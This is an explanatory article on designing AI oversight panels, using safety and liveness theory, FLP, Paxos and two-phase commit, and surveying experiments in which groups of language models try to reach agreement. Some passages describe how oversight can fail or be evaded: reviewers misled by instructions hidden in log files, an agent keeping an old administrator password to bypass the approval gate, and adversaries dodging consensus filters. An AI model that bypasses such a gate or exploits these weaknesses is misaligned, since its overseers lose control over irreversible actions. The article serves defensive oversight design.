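# Safety and Liveness in AI Oversight Panels: What to Do When Reviewers Do Not Agree in Time

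## What do safety and liveness mean for a panel that approves AI actions?

An AI oversight panel is a set of reviewers, which may be language models, people or both, whose approvals an AI system must collect before it can carry out an action. Such panels now matter in practice because AI agents control databases, cloud servers and access rights, where one wrong command can do irreversible damage. A panel can fail by letting a harmful action through or by delaying a good one until approval no longer helps. Computer scientists have studied the same two failures since the 1970s in programs that run as several processes at once, where the first is a violation of safety and the second a violation of liveness.

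Most of that theory applies to panels. The one major exception is its usual assumption that a component that follows the rules also computes the right answer, because a reviewer can follow every voting rule and still be wrong about the action.

### A request to delete backups

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an AI agent that manages a company's database and must keep disk use below 80%. A storage alert leads the agent to a backup volume that is 95% full, where it finds a directory named "active". The agent takes the name to mean backups still in progress and decides to delete the contents. The directory actually holds the restore points, the copies engineers would use to rebuild the database after a disk failure. The delete command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so neither a syntax check nor an access rule stops it.

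Now put a panel in the way. The agent is the proposer: it submits the deletion together with its evidence. Seven reviewers, the number that He and Yu's prototype assigns to high-risk requests, must each judge whether the files are the only usable restore point. A reviewer approves, rejects, abstains or fails to answer. A separate component, the gate, counts the verdicts, and only the gate can make the deletion run. It requires a threshold of q approvals out of N reviewers, say five out of seven. It also has a deadline, perhaps ten minutes after the request, at which it stops waiting and takes a default action such as refusing. (The prototype is more elaborate. It weights approvals by confidence and gives some specialist reviewers a veto.)

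The same agent will also make requests that deserve approval. He and Yu give the example of a request to delete files older than thirty days from a directory of historical backups, which is ordinary housekeeping if good restore points exist elsewhere. The request includes a machine-checked condition called "active-restores-exist", but the underlying query counts backup volumes. Emptying a volume does not change that count, so the condition would still hold after the last usable snapshot was gone, and a person or a model therefore has to look at what the files are.

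### Something bad, something good

Lamport (1977) introduced the terms safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. According to a later note on the paper, Lamport borrowed the names from Petri nets, a formal model of concurrent processes in which they mean something different. Lamport (1980) added the value judgement in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, describing safety as "something bad never happens" and liveness as "something good must eventually happen". That paper writes a liveness property as REQUESTED leads to DONE, meaning that whenever REQUESTED holds, DONE holds then or later.

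An oversight panel is safe if its gate never lets a harmful action run, and live if it eventually approves every acceptable action. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, by Owicki and Lamport, includes among its examples of liveness the property that every request for service eventually gets an answer. That property isn't enough for an oversight panel, because a panel that promptly rejected everything would have it.

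Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both notions exact. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of executions, namely the permitted ones. Then:

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that is already beyond repair, meaning that no continuation whatever would bring it back into P.
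- P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is beyond repair, meaning that every one of them has some continuation that lies in P.

Deleting the only restore point is beyond repair in this sense, but waiting is not, because the fifth approval could still arrive in the next state, however long the gate has waited. An auditor with a finite log can therefore sometimes prove that safety failed, but can never prove from the log alone that liveness failed. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) uses this test of whether a failure is beyond repair to state the classical distinction.

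Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The panel can illustrate their short proof. Let P be the requirement that the deletion runs, but not before five reviewers have approved it. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, which is "the deletion does not run before five approvals". S permits executions in which the deletion never runs, and these are the only executions in S that P forbids. Let L be the set of all executions except those that are in S but not in P. L contains every execution in which the deletion runs at some point, whether before or after five approvals, so L is the liveness property "the deletion eventually runs". The executions in both S and L are exactly those in P.

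We still need to show that L is always a liveness property. Suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. Then all its continuations would lie in S but outside P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which is impossible because S is the smallest safety property containing P.

The theorem is a reason to specify both safety and liveness, but a weaker one than it may appear, because Alpern and Schneider prove in the same paper that every property of a system with more than one state is also the intersection of two liveness properties. Separating safety from liveness is useful in practice because they need different proofs. A safety proof shows that some condition holds at every step, while a liveness proof shows that the system keeps getting closer to a goal. The theorem also covers only requirements that each execution meets or breaks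 by itself. "A harmful request has less than a 1% chance of approval" describes the whole range of executions a panel might produce, so no single execution can meet or break it. Much of what an operator wants from AI reviewers has this statistical form.

Deadlines complicate the classification too. "The gate approves an acceptable request within ten minutes" is formally a safety property, because the log will show any violation once ten minutes have passed. Lamport makes the same point in *Session 9 Liveness* with a program that has a billion years to finish. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes more generally that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety. For a panel, it is still useful to call timely approval a liveness matter, since missed deadlines have the same causes as liveness failures: missing votes, slow messages, and reviewers who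 will not commit themselves.

### Why neither property is worth much alone

A panel that never approves anything is perfectly safe. Lamport teaches this with the rule that only one process at a time may execute a certain stretch of code, called a critical section. An algorithm satisfies the rule trivially if no process ever enters that section. The documentation for P, a language for modelling distributed systems, warns of the same problem in a system that drops every request. At the other extreme, a gate that approves each request on arrival is perfectly live, but the restore points are gone within seconds.

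The two properties therefore correspond to two errors, and an operator has to measure both.

| The request | Gate runs it | Gate rejects it | Gate has not decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: the files are the only restore point | False approval | Correct | No harm from the deletion |
| Acceptable: other good restore points exist | Correct | False refusal | False refusal, once the delay defeats the purpose |

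He and Yu follow this practice for their prototype, using an unsafe approval rate and a false rejection rate, which counts rejections of safe requests. An operator who cares about liveness would also want to count lost time.

In the right-hand column, the errors are no longer symmetric. Indecision protects the files when the request is harmful, but it is itself the failure when the request is acceptable. An explicit rejection doesn't quite fit the formal scheme, because a log that ends in "rejected" could in principle continue with a later approval. To conclude that the approval will never come, we need to know the gate's rules, such as a rule that rejections are final.

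A gate cannot guarantee liveness by itself. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that mechanisms that monitor a system step by step and halt it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. A gate that counts votes is such a mechanism, so it can block the deletion but cannot make a reviewer answer. Schneider also notes that forbidding more never violates a safety rule, even if the policy forbids everything. A designer can therefore keep adding checks that improve safety on paper while the panel becomes less and less useful.

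### Three meanings of "safe"

People can mean any of three things when they call an approval system safe, and a voting protocol can provide only some of them.

One safety property is agreement, which means that reviewers or gates do not reach conflicting decisions. For example, a company might have two copies of its last good snapshot, on volumes A and B. One request asks to delete A because B exists, and another asks to delete B because A exists. Either is acceptable alone, but if two copies of the gate handle the requests separately, both deletions can run and no snapshot is left. A protocol can prevent this by letting each reviewer approve only one change to a given state of the system. If approval takes five of seven reviewers, any two approving groups share at least three. Conflicting approvals would need all three to sign twice, which cannot happen if at most two reviewers are willing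 to break the rules. He and Yu's prototype also ties every vote to a counter that advances when the system changes, so deleting A voids any earlier approvals for deleting B. This works only if both volumes share a counter, and He and Yu mention that practical implementations split the counter by resource to avoid bottlenecks.

Another is what He and Yu call gate integrity, which means that no action bypasses the gate and the gate runs nothing without valid, current votes from the reviewers it selected. Security engineers know this requirement from the reference monitor, the component of an operating system that checks every access. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a published security control, requires such a monitor to be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough" to analyse and test. Signatures and access rights can enforce gate integrity. He and Yu prove it for their design, assuming that nobody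 has stolen the signing keys or altered the list of reviewers, that every change to the system passes through the gate, and that the gate's code rejects whatever fails verification. The proof no longer applies if, for example, the agent still has an old administrator password for the backup volume, because it could then change the volume without going through the gate.

Most people, however, mean that the panel never approves a harmful action. This is still a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because losing the last restore point is a definite event that nothing can undo. But Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce every safety property, and the gate cannot enforce this one because it can check the signed verdicts but not whether the other snapshot will restore.

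He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, turn this into a set of simple theorems. Even if no reviewer is malicious, five of them can sincerely approve the harmful deletion. The protocol then reaches a wrong decision, although every signature is valid and nobody has voted twice. Now suppose there are two possible cases, one where the second snapshot is sound and one where it is corrupt, and the gate receives the same evidence file and the same five approvals in both. A rule that uses only the file and the approvals must give the same result in each case, so if it approves the safe deletion, it also approves the disastrous one. To exclude false approvals, the designer must therefore add something from outside the vote. He and Yu list the candidates: a deterministic test of validity, a trusted verifier, independently justified evidence, or a bound on how many rule-abiding reviewers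 will endorse the same bad action.

The theorems place no limit on how badly reviewers may judge, so they do not show that real panels often approve disasters. They do show that assurance has to come from testing for specific hazards or from the quality of the reviewers. For the backup volume, the gate could require a successful test restore from another snapshot before it allows any deletion. That test would be better evidence than seven reviewers' opinions, but only about the hazard that somebody thought to test. For everything else, the designer depends on how good the reviewers are, which has to be measured. He and Yu accept this in their prototype paper, which proves gate integrity but gives only a statistical estimate of the risk that a harmful action gets through.

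### How a reviewer can fail

The simplest failure is silence, when a reviewer returns no verdict because a server crashes, a message is lost, or the person on call is asleep. In He and Yu's prototype, a model has twenty seconds per call and at most two retries if its output is malformed, so a reviewer that cannot produce a readable verdict also ends up silent. Under a fixed threshold, silence cannot cause a false approval because it adds no approvals, but it can cause a false refusal. An abstention has the same effect on the count, but it shows that the reviewer is still responding.

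A Byzantine reviewer may do anything, including lie, collude with others or withhold its vote at the worst moment. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which asks how loyal generals can agree on a plan when traitors try to confuse them. The traitors represent faulty components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system. On the panel, this could be a reviewer that sends "approve" to one copy of the gate and "reject" to another, perhaps because an attacker has hidden instructions in the log files it reads. Designers normally assume an upper limit, f, on the number of such reviewers. Byzantine reviewers can endanger agreement, push through a harmful action or block a good one.

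The mistaken reviewer is wrong about the files but follows the protocol by answering in time, signing once and giving every gate the same answer. He and Yu call this an epistemic fault, and they stress that an "honest" quorum is honest only in following the procedure. The consequences depend on whether the mistakes coincide. If five reviewers misread the word "active" just as the agent did, the gate lets the deletion through. If the request is acceptable but three reviewers needlessly reject it or abstain, at most four approvals remain, and the panel blocks routine maintenance.

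Counting mistaken reviewers as Byzantine may be a sound, cautious simplification, as He and Yu grant, but it hides the difference between errors that lead several reviewers to back the same bad action and errors that only lose votes. It can also make the fault bound f useless. If all seven reviewers run on the same model and read the same misleading log, a single common cause can mislead them all, and f would have to be seven.

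The gate often cannot distinguish between these failures. Suppose that a minute before the deadline, the backup request has four approvals, one rejection and two missing votes. The missing reviewers may have crashed, may be slow, or may be withholding their votes on purpose. The rejection may be an error, or it may come from the only reviewer who checked the other snapshot.

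## Why can a panel not guarantee both at all times?

If the two missing reviewers in that example are slow, the gate should wait for them. If they have crashed, waiting is pointless. The gate cannot distinguish the two cases. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that when several machines must reach a common decision and messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic procedure can guarantee both that they never contradict each other and that they eventually decide, even if at most one of them ever fails. This theorem, usually called FLP after the three surnames, applies only to some oversight panels, depending on who has to agree with whom.

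### What the theorem assumes

FLP is about consensus, in which several processes each start with a value, 0 or 1, and exchange messages until they agree on one. Suppose the company removes the gate because it might crash. The seven reviewers then face the same problem, since they must agree among themselves whether to run the backup deletion (0 for reject, 1 for approve).

Fischer and colleagues require only that no two reviewers decide differently, that both outcomes be possible, and that at least one reviewer eventually decide. The second condition excludes the trivial rule "always reject". They also assume mild failures, in which at most one reviewer stops, no reviewer lies, and the network delivers every message exactly once.

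The difficulty comes from timing, because a message may take any length of time and a reviewer may work at any speed. The reviewers have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and none of them can tell whether another has died or is very slow. Each reviewer also follows a deterministic program, so the same messages in the same order always produce the same behaviour.

Under these assumptions, any protocol that can produce either decision, but never both in the same run, has at least one possible run in which nobody ever decides.

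### How to keep seven reviewers undecided

A state is undecided, or "bivalent" in the terminology of Fischer and colleagues, if it can still lead to either outcome depending on the order in which messages arrive. The proof first shows that some starting state is undecided, and then that messages can arrive in an order that keeps the system undecided forever.

The first step uses a line of eight starting positions, from seven rejections to seven approvals, with one reviewer's opinion changed each time. Suppose that seven rejections always lead to "reject" and seven approvals to "approve". If every position had a fixed outcome, two neighbours in the line would have different outcomes while differing only in one reviewer's opinion, say the fourth's. If the fourth reviewer stops before sending anything, the other six must decide without it, because the protocol has to tolerate one failure. They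 receive the same messages in both positions, so they reach the same decision in both. At least one of the two positions therefore does not have a fixed outcome.

For the second step, take any undecided state and any message m still in transit. m can always be delivered, perhaps after some other messages, in a way that leaves the outcome undecided. Suppose this were false. Then delivering m would always fix the outcome, sometimes as "reject" and sometimes as "approve", and one other delivery, m′, would have to make the difference. Say that delivering m alone fixes "reject", while delivering m′ and then m fixes "approve".

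- If m and m′ go to different reviewers, their order cannot matter. Delivering m and then m′ must give the same state as m′ and then m. But the first route passes through a state already fixed on "reject", and the second ends in one fixed on "approve".
- If both go to the same reviewer, let that reviewer pause before receiving either. The other six must eventually decide without it, since for all they know it is dead. When it resumes, m alone would still lead to "reject" and m′ followed by m to "approve", although the six have already decided.

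Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the state can remain undecided after m is delivered. An adversary who controls only timing can therefore go round the reviewers in turn, delivering each one's oldest waiting message after whatever other deliveries are needed to keep the state undecided. Every message arrives and every reviewer keeps working, but the panel never decides. Gilbert and Lynch point out in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that nothing fails in this run. The protocol stalls because it has to tolerate a crash, whether or not one happens.

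The theorem does not imply that such a run is likely, and delays in ordinary networks are not timed to keep a vote open. Fischer and colleagues write that their results do not show that such problems "cannot be 'solved' in practice". They also prove that if a strict majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies during the run, the living ones always reach a decision, even though nobody knows in advance which ones are dead. The theorem rules out that guarantee when a process can stop partway through without warning.

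The blog post *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, on kirancodes.me, applies FLP to teams of coding agents and argues that the result will still apply to smarter models. This is right where FLP's assumptions hold, since none of them concerns intelligence, and an agent stuck in a tool call that never returns looks much like a slow one. But the post takes safety to mean that the software satisfies the user's specification, while FLP's safety condition is only that the processes agree.

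### Flipping coins

The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways later work got around the theorem: randomisation, timing assumptions, failure detectors (components that report which processes seem to have crashed) and stronger synchronisation mechanisms. Randomisation and timing assumptions are the standard ones.

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, responded to an early version of the theorem by dropping determinism. The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2022) restates the protocol in a simple form for 2f + 1 processes of which f may crash. With seven reviewers and up to three crashes, each round works like this:

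1. Every reviewer sends its current opinion to all the others and waits until it has four opinions.
2. If all four match, it sends everyone a proposal for that value. Otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for four of these second messages.
3. If all four propose the same value, it decides that value. If at least one does, it adopts the value as its opinion for the next round. If all four are blank, it flips a coin for its next opinion.

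A proposal needs four matching opinions out of seven. Any two groups of four share a member, so a round cannot contain proposals for both values. If one reviewer decides after seeing four proposals, every other reviewer that completes the round hears from at least one of those four proposers, adopts the value, and decides it in the next round. Whenever nobody decides, the coin flips have some chance of giving every reviewer the same opinion. Seven fair coins all land the same way once in 64 throws on average.

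The protocol can still run forever, but the probability of this is zero, even against an adversary who knows everything about the system. Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may be exponential, although it stays constant if the number of faults grows no faster than the square root of N, the number of processes. The version for Byzantine faults requires N to be more than five times the number of faulty processes, so a panel of seven could tolerate only one faulty member.

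A worse problem for an oversight panel is that coin flips can lead it to approve an action that most of its members rejected. Suppose six reviewers reject the deletion and one approves it. The network may deliver the lone approval among the first four opinions that each reviewer receives. Nobody then has four matching opinions, so everyone sends a blank and flips a coin. With probability 1 in 128, all seven coins come up "approve", and the panel approves the deletion in the next round. This does not violate the protocol, whose only constraint on the outcome is that reviewers who all start with the same opinion must end with it. Coin flips therefore suit questions on which either answer is acceptable, such as which of two routine jobs goes first. The randomness in a language model's output does not automatically provide the coin, since a model may give the same answer every time.

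### Waiting for the network to settle

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, kept determinism but weakened the timing assumption. In one version of their model, message delay has an upper bound, but nobody knows it in advance. In the other, the bound is known but holds only from some unknown moment onward, called the global stabilisation time. A panel might face the second situation if a model provider goes down for an hour and then resumes answering within twenty seconds.

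Dwork and colleagues' protocols never allow disagreement, whatever happens to the messages, but they guarantee a decision only once the bound holds. The bound needs to hold only long enough for the protocol to finish. Dwork and colleagues also show that a protocol that works in every run where the network eventually settles is safe even in runs where it never does. If two reviewers disagreed in a run that never settles, they would do so at some finite moment. The network could still settle after that moment, which would give a run that settles and contains a disagreement, contrary to the assumption. This is Alpern and Schneider's test again, because a violation of a safety property is already beyond repair after a finite part of the run.

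In each of the protocols, a process tries to get the others to adopt a value it has found acceptable. It decides on that value only when enough of them have acknowledged the change, so that no other value can become acceptable later. If the network fails partway through, the attempt may fail, but it can't produce two conflicting decisions.

A system needs at least 2t + 1 processes to tolerate t crashes and at least 3t + 1 to tolerate t Byzantine processes, with or without signatures. Seven reviewers can therefore tolerate three crashes or two Byzantine members. Gilbert and Lynch report that when up to f processes may crash, f + 2 rounds of timely messages are necessary and sufficient to reach agreement, so a panel that must tolerate three crashes needs five rounds.

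Most practical consensus systems rely on partial synchrony, according to Gilbert and Lynch, and proposals for AI agents have adopted it. He and Yu assume it in their analysis of honest quorums. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, states its agreement property without any timing assumption, but its liveness property depends on partial synchrony. It adds that "a liveness property asserted without a synchrony assumption is false". That is fair for deterministic consensus but too strong in general, since Ben-Or's protocol decides with probability 1 without any timing assumption.

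Partial synchrony means that the network eventually stabilises, but not by any particular time. For servers, this may take seconds. If the missing reviewer is a person asleep at three in the morning, the network in effect doesn't stabilise until they wake up.

### A broken link between two gates

The CAP theorem, another well-known impossibility result, began as Eric Brewer's 2000 conjecture that a web service cannot combine consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions. A partition splits the servers into groups that cannot communicate. Gilbert and Lynch read the theorem as a case of the conflict between safety and liveness. Consistency is a safety property because it requires every response to be correct, and availability is a liveness property because it requires every request to get a response eventually.

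Gilbert and Lynch's proof also applies to a panel with two copies of the gate, in different data centres, that share a record of which snapshots exist. If the link between them fails, the second copy may receive a request to delete snapshot B when it cannot check whether the first has just approved deleting snapshot A. If it relies on its old record, it may destroy the last snapshot. If it waits for the link, it may never answer the request. It could also refuse, which protects the data but blocks the deletion even when A is intact. Gilbert and Lynch point out that the same error can happen without a partition, because a copy that must eventually answer may treat a slow link as broken.

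Neither CAP nor FLP immediately implies the other. CAP allows the network to lose messages but concerns an easier task, reading and writing one shared record. In FLP, every message arrives, but the processes have to agree.

Engineers rarely make one choice for a whole system. Gilbert and Lynch describe services that keep answering read-only requests during a partition but hold back changes. They also discuss an airline booking system that can use slightly old data while the plane is mostly empty but needs more accurate data as it fills. Similarly, a backup gate could accept a slightly outdated count of good snapshots when forty are left, but require an exact count when only two are left.

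### What one gate with a deadline gives up

FLP does not stop the single gate in the running example from always reaching a decision, because the gate has a clock and no other component has to reach the same decision independently. As long as the gate keeps working, every request ends in an approval or, by the deadline, a refusal.

A gate that refuses when approvals are late gives up the guarantee that good actions get through. Suppose five approvals are required and all seven reviewers would approve the clean-up of files older than thirty days, but three of their messages take eleven minutes. The gate has only four approvals at the deadline, so it refuses. It would have the same four if the other three reviewers had found a problem and their rejections were late. Any rule that approves in the first case also approves in the second, where only four reviewers support the action. So without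 a bound on delay, no gate can meet the deadline, respect the threshold and approve everything that five reviewers support, even if no adversary controls the timing.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Mazières (2019), in *Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network*, defends a similar choice for the payment system Stellar, where a safety failure lets somebody spend the same digital money twice and a liveness failure delays a payment. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports that in experiments with groups of language models, failed attempts at consensus mostly ended without agreement rather than with a corrupted value, which suggests that such groups already lean towards delay.

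### Unanimity and two-phase commit

Now suppose the operator raises the threshold to seven out of seven. A single rejection then blocks the deletion, so consensus is no longer the right model, because it treats both values alike. A better model is atomic commitment, a database problem in which several machines hold parts of one transaction and must all commit it or all abort it. In *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004), the machines can commit only after every one of them has declared itself prepared, and any machine that has not yet done so may abort on its own.

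Guerraoui, Hadzilacos and colleagues define the strict version in *The weakest failure detectors to solve Quittable Consensus and Non-Blocking Atomic Commit*. Every working participant eventually learns an outcome, and no two learn different ones. "Commit" requires that everybody voted yes, and "abort" requires that somebody voted no or that a failure really occurred. Participants therefore can't abort just because a message is slow, so they need reliable information about whether anything has failed. Brooker (2014) explains that this makes the problem harder than consensus in one important sense, because it can't be solved with a type of fallible failure detector that is good enough for consensus.

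Working systems usually relax the condition. Gray and Lamport require a commit only if the entire network works correctly and on time throughout the protocol. A late answer then counts as a fault, and a timeout can trigger an abort. A panel that needs unanimous approval by a deadline follows the same rule. It must refuse if any reviewer rejects, and it may refuse if it merely suspects that a reviewer has failed.

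Guerraoui and colleagues also describe a variant of consensus that panels could learn from, called "quittable" consensus, in which the participants may agree to quit and take a default action, but only if a failure has occurred. A decision to quit therefore always means that something broke, whereas an abort in the commitment problem can also mean that somebody objected. An agent should reconsider the deletion if a reviewer objected to it, but can reasonably submit the request again if a server failed.

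The classic protocol for atomic commitment is two-phase commit. With the gate as coordinator, it would run as follows.

1. The gate asks all seven reviewers to prepare. A willing reviewer answers "prepared" and can no longer withdraw. It also may not approve any conflicting change until it learns the outcome. An unwilling reviewer aborts.
2. If all seven answers are "prepared", the gate records a decision to commit, runs the deletion and informs everyone. If an answer is missing at the deadline, or a reviewer has aborted, the gate records an abort and informs everyone of that.

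A reviewer that crashes before voting causes only an abort. A gate crash is more dangerous if it comes after all seven reviewers have answered "prepared". Suppose the gate crashes at that point while handling a request to delete snapshot A, and a new request arrives to delete snapshot B. If the gate managed to delete A, approving the new request would destroy the last copy. The reviewers can ask one another, and any reviewer that had aborted or heard the outcome could tell the rest, but here each knows only that it said yes. Checking volume A is also inconclusive if the delete command might still be on its way. So all seven must withhold approval for B until somebody repairs the gate.

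According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, a process that is uncertain in this way cannot decide on its own, and every atomic commitment protocol can leave processes blocked if communication may fail. Fischer and colleagues had noticed a "window of vulnerability" in the asynchronous commit protocols of their day, a period in which one delayed process can make all the others wait indefinitely. They deduced from their theorem that every such protocol has one.

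Designers have tried to close the window by adding steps. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes three-phase commit, which adds a "pre-commit" message and aborts if the coordinator crashes before all the acknowledgements arrive, but it often prefers two-phase commit among participants that are each replicated. Other designs appoint a new coordinator when the first one fails. Gray and Lamport objected that they knew of no such design with a complete algorithm and a proof that it meets a clearly stated correctness condition. They asked what a participant should do when it receives messages from two processes that both claim to be the current coordinator. They argued that preventing this situation is as hard as the commit problem itself.

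### Where the impossibility returns in full

An operator can keep spare copies of the gate in case it crashes, but the copies then have to agree. Gray and Lamport's solution, Paxos Commit, uses 2F + 1 coordinators and makes progress if F + 1 of them are working, so three copies of the gate survive one crash. It relies on the consensus algorithm Paxos. A copy that acts as leader proposes an outcome under a numbered ballot. If another copy takes over, it picks a higher number and first asks a majority what they have already accepted. If an outcome might already have won, the new leader must propose it again. Otherwise, it may choose freely. Any two majorities overlap, so a new leader cannot overlook an earlier decision. Two rival leaders can never produce contradictory outcomes, but progress needs a single working leader for long enough. FLP applies fully here, since an unlucky pattern of delays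 can keep replacing the leader. Companies accept that risk. For example, *Consus* (2016) describes the database Spanner as two-phase commit in which Paxos replicates every participant.

Giving each copy its own deadline does not help. The fifth approval may reach one copy a second before the ten minutes are up and another copy a second after. The first then runs the deletion, while the second reports a refusal and might approve deleting the other snapshot. To prevent this, the copies would have to agree on whether the vote came in time, which is again a consensus problem. Better clocks are not enough either. Dwork and colleagues cite a proof by Dolev and others that, without an upper bound on message delay, no consensus protocol can tolerate a single crash, even if the processors run in step.

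The impossibility can also return when the reviewers must agree on one of several versions of an action. Suppose the agent offers to delete the old files, compress them or move them elsewhere. The panel still has a default if "none of these" is an acceptable answer. But if the space has to be freed, no plan can serve as the default, and the problem is ordinary consensus. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes how language models revise their answers as they deliberate, so an apparent agreement may dissolve in the next round. The post on kirancodes.me reports coding agents that keep reversing one another's design decisions. It considers appointing a supervisor to choose, but objects that some agents' work would then be lost. That loss doesn't make agreement impossible, because a supervisor that never crashes can always choose. FLP matters only once a replacement has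 to be ready to take over.

Allowing more than one outcome makes the problem only slightly easier. Gilbert and Lynch report that processes can guarantee to end with at most k different values only if at most k − 1 of them crash. To tolerate one crash, a panel must therefore accept that two different plans may be carried out, which is no use if one plan moves the files that the other deletes.

In the last case, the decision must not default either way. If the disk will be full at midnight, refusing the deletion may stop the database, and approving it may destroy the only restore point. The operator might then let the gate approve only on five approvals and refuse only on three explicit rejections. With four approvals and two rejections, the seventh reviewer's vote decides the outcome, and if that reviewer has crashed, the gate can neither approve nor refuse. Deciding on the six available votes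 would amount to a default. If the reviewers had to settle the question among themselves, the FLP result would apply again.

The obvious repair is to replace the failed reviewer. A single gate can accept a new list of reviewers from its operator, but replicated gates must first agree on the list, and Mazières observes of closed systems of this kind that "it's difficult to reach consensus when your consensus protocol is no longer live".

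## How often do AI reviewers fail to agree?

The FLP theorem shows that a group can stay undecided forever, but not how often this happens. Since late 2025, several research teams have asked groups of language models to reach agreement and counted how often they failed. The failure rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the models, the network and the task. These rates do not apply directly to oversight panels, because a panel judges one fixed request, while the models in most of these experiments had to converge on a shared value.

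### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, the agents send one another a number with a short justification and then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agreement is valid only if all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

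This should be easy because every message arrives and the rounds are synchronised, so FLP does not apply. If nobody is malicious, the agents could agree in one round by all switching to the smallest number. But their instructions contained only advice to look at what most others were proposing, which is little help when everybody starts with a different number. Of 600 runs without adversaries, 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. The rate also fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

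The wording of the instructions also affected agreement. In one version, agents were told that malicious agents might be present, and in another, that there were none. Every agent was honest in both cases, but with Qwen3-14B, the warning cut valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1% and doubled the time to converge.

The experiment then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Agreement became much rarer, and nearly all the failures were timeouts rather than invalid results. This is only weak evidence of safety, because the malicious agents were told they would win if the deadline passed without agreement, and they gained nothing by steering the group towards a number of their own. An attacker who wants the backups deleted needs approvals rather than a timeout, and the experiment didn't test that kind of attacker.

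### Removing the extremes

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked whether classical algorithms could repair such failures. They gave a similar number game to fifteen honest agents, all running the small model Llama-3.2-3B, plus a varying number of malicious ones. The 3t + 1 bound for Byzantine faults applies here too, so some algorithm could reach agreement with up to seven malicious agents. The language models failed with far fewer, and in one set of ten trials with two malicious agents, they agreed only once.

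Anand and Pappas then put a filter in front of each honest agent. The filter removed the highest and lowest numbers before the model saw them, taking as many from each end as there were malicious agents. Agreement rose to about 100%. Without the filter, groups facing six malicious agents did not agree in any trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The filter also raised agreement from 60% to 100% when it was set for six malicious agents but there were none. So part of its benefit comes from narrowing the range of numbers the models choose from, whether or not there are attackers. The test of the filter as a defence was easy, because the malicious agents pushed towards the ends of the range and did not know about it. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary proposing moderate numbers could evade the filter. On a second network, where not every agent could hear every other, unfiltered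 groups already agreed most of the time and the filter added little.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a threshold already has the same effect as filtering out extreme votes. For example, requiring five approvals out of seven is equivalent to sorting the verdicts with rejections first, removing two from each end, and requiring the remaining three to be approvals. Those three are all approvals exactly when at least five reviewers approved. Filtering can't do much more than that, since a malicious approval looks just like a sincere one.

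### When is an agreement stable enough to stop?

Unlike the number game, most questions for reviewers have a right answer, so an early majority can be wrong. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, two models answer 17 to a maths problem and a third answers 13. After they read one another's reasoning, one of the first two switches to 13, giving the correct answer a majority. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17.

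The paper's protocol, Aegean, therefore stops only when enough models give the same answer for a set number of consecutive rounds. On a set of school maths problems, accepting the first majority gave 85% accuracy, and requiring the majority to last two rounds gave about 98%. Requiring a third or fourth round took longer without improving accuracy. Requiring more than a simple majority didn't help either. With five models on olympiad problems, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or five had to agree, but waiting for all five took 26% longer than waiting for three.

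Waiting for every model takes a long time because some are much slower than others. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the fastest model averaged about 6 seconds per round and the slowest 371. Which model was slowest varied from round to round, so an operator could not avoid the delay by always leaving out the same model.

Aegean has a proof that its later answers are never worse than its earlier ones, but the proof assumes that a model shown several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. A test in the paper shows that this assumption is only roughly true. Llama 3.1-8B's score on AIME problems rose from 3% to 54.4% after it read solutions by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 itself had scored 70%, so on at least 15% of the problems Llama was shown a correct solution and still answered wrongly.

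### Do newer models agree more often?

Some AI agents do fail to agree. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, tested ChatGPT 5.6-sol in a game with conflicting interests. Thirty-six agents had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half earned more if the group settled on red and half if it settled on blue, but none earned anything unless all 36 agreed. Each agent saw only its neighbours' choices.

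ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, and six older open-weight models together did so in 165 of 2,160. These totals understate the gap, because the open models also played easier versions of the game, including one in which every message reached the whole group. In the six versions that all seven models played, the open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080 games.

For ChatGPT 5.6-sol, agreement depended a lot on the shape of the network. The table shows how many games out of 30 ended in agreement.

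| Network | With messages to neighbours | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 30 | 28 |
| Short paths between all agents | 30 | 23 |
| Nine tight groups of four | 18 | 0 |

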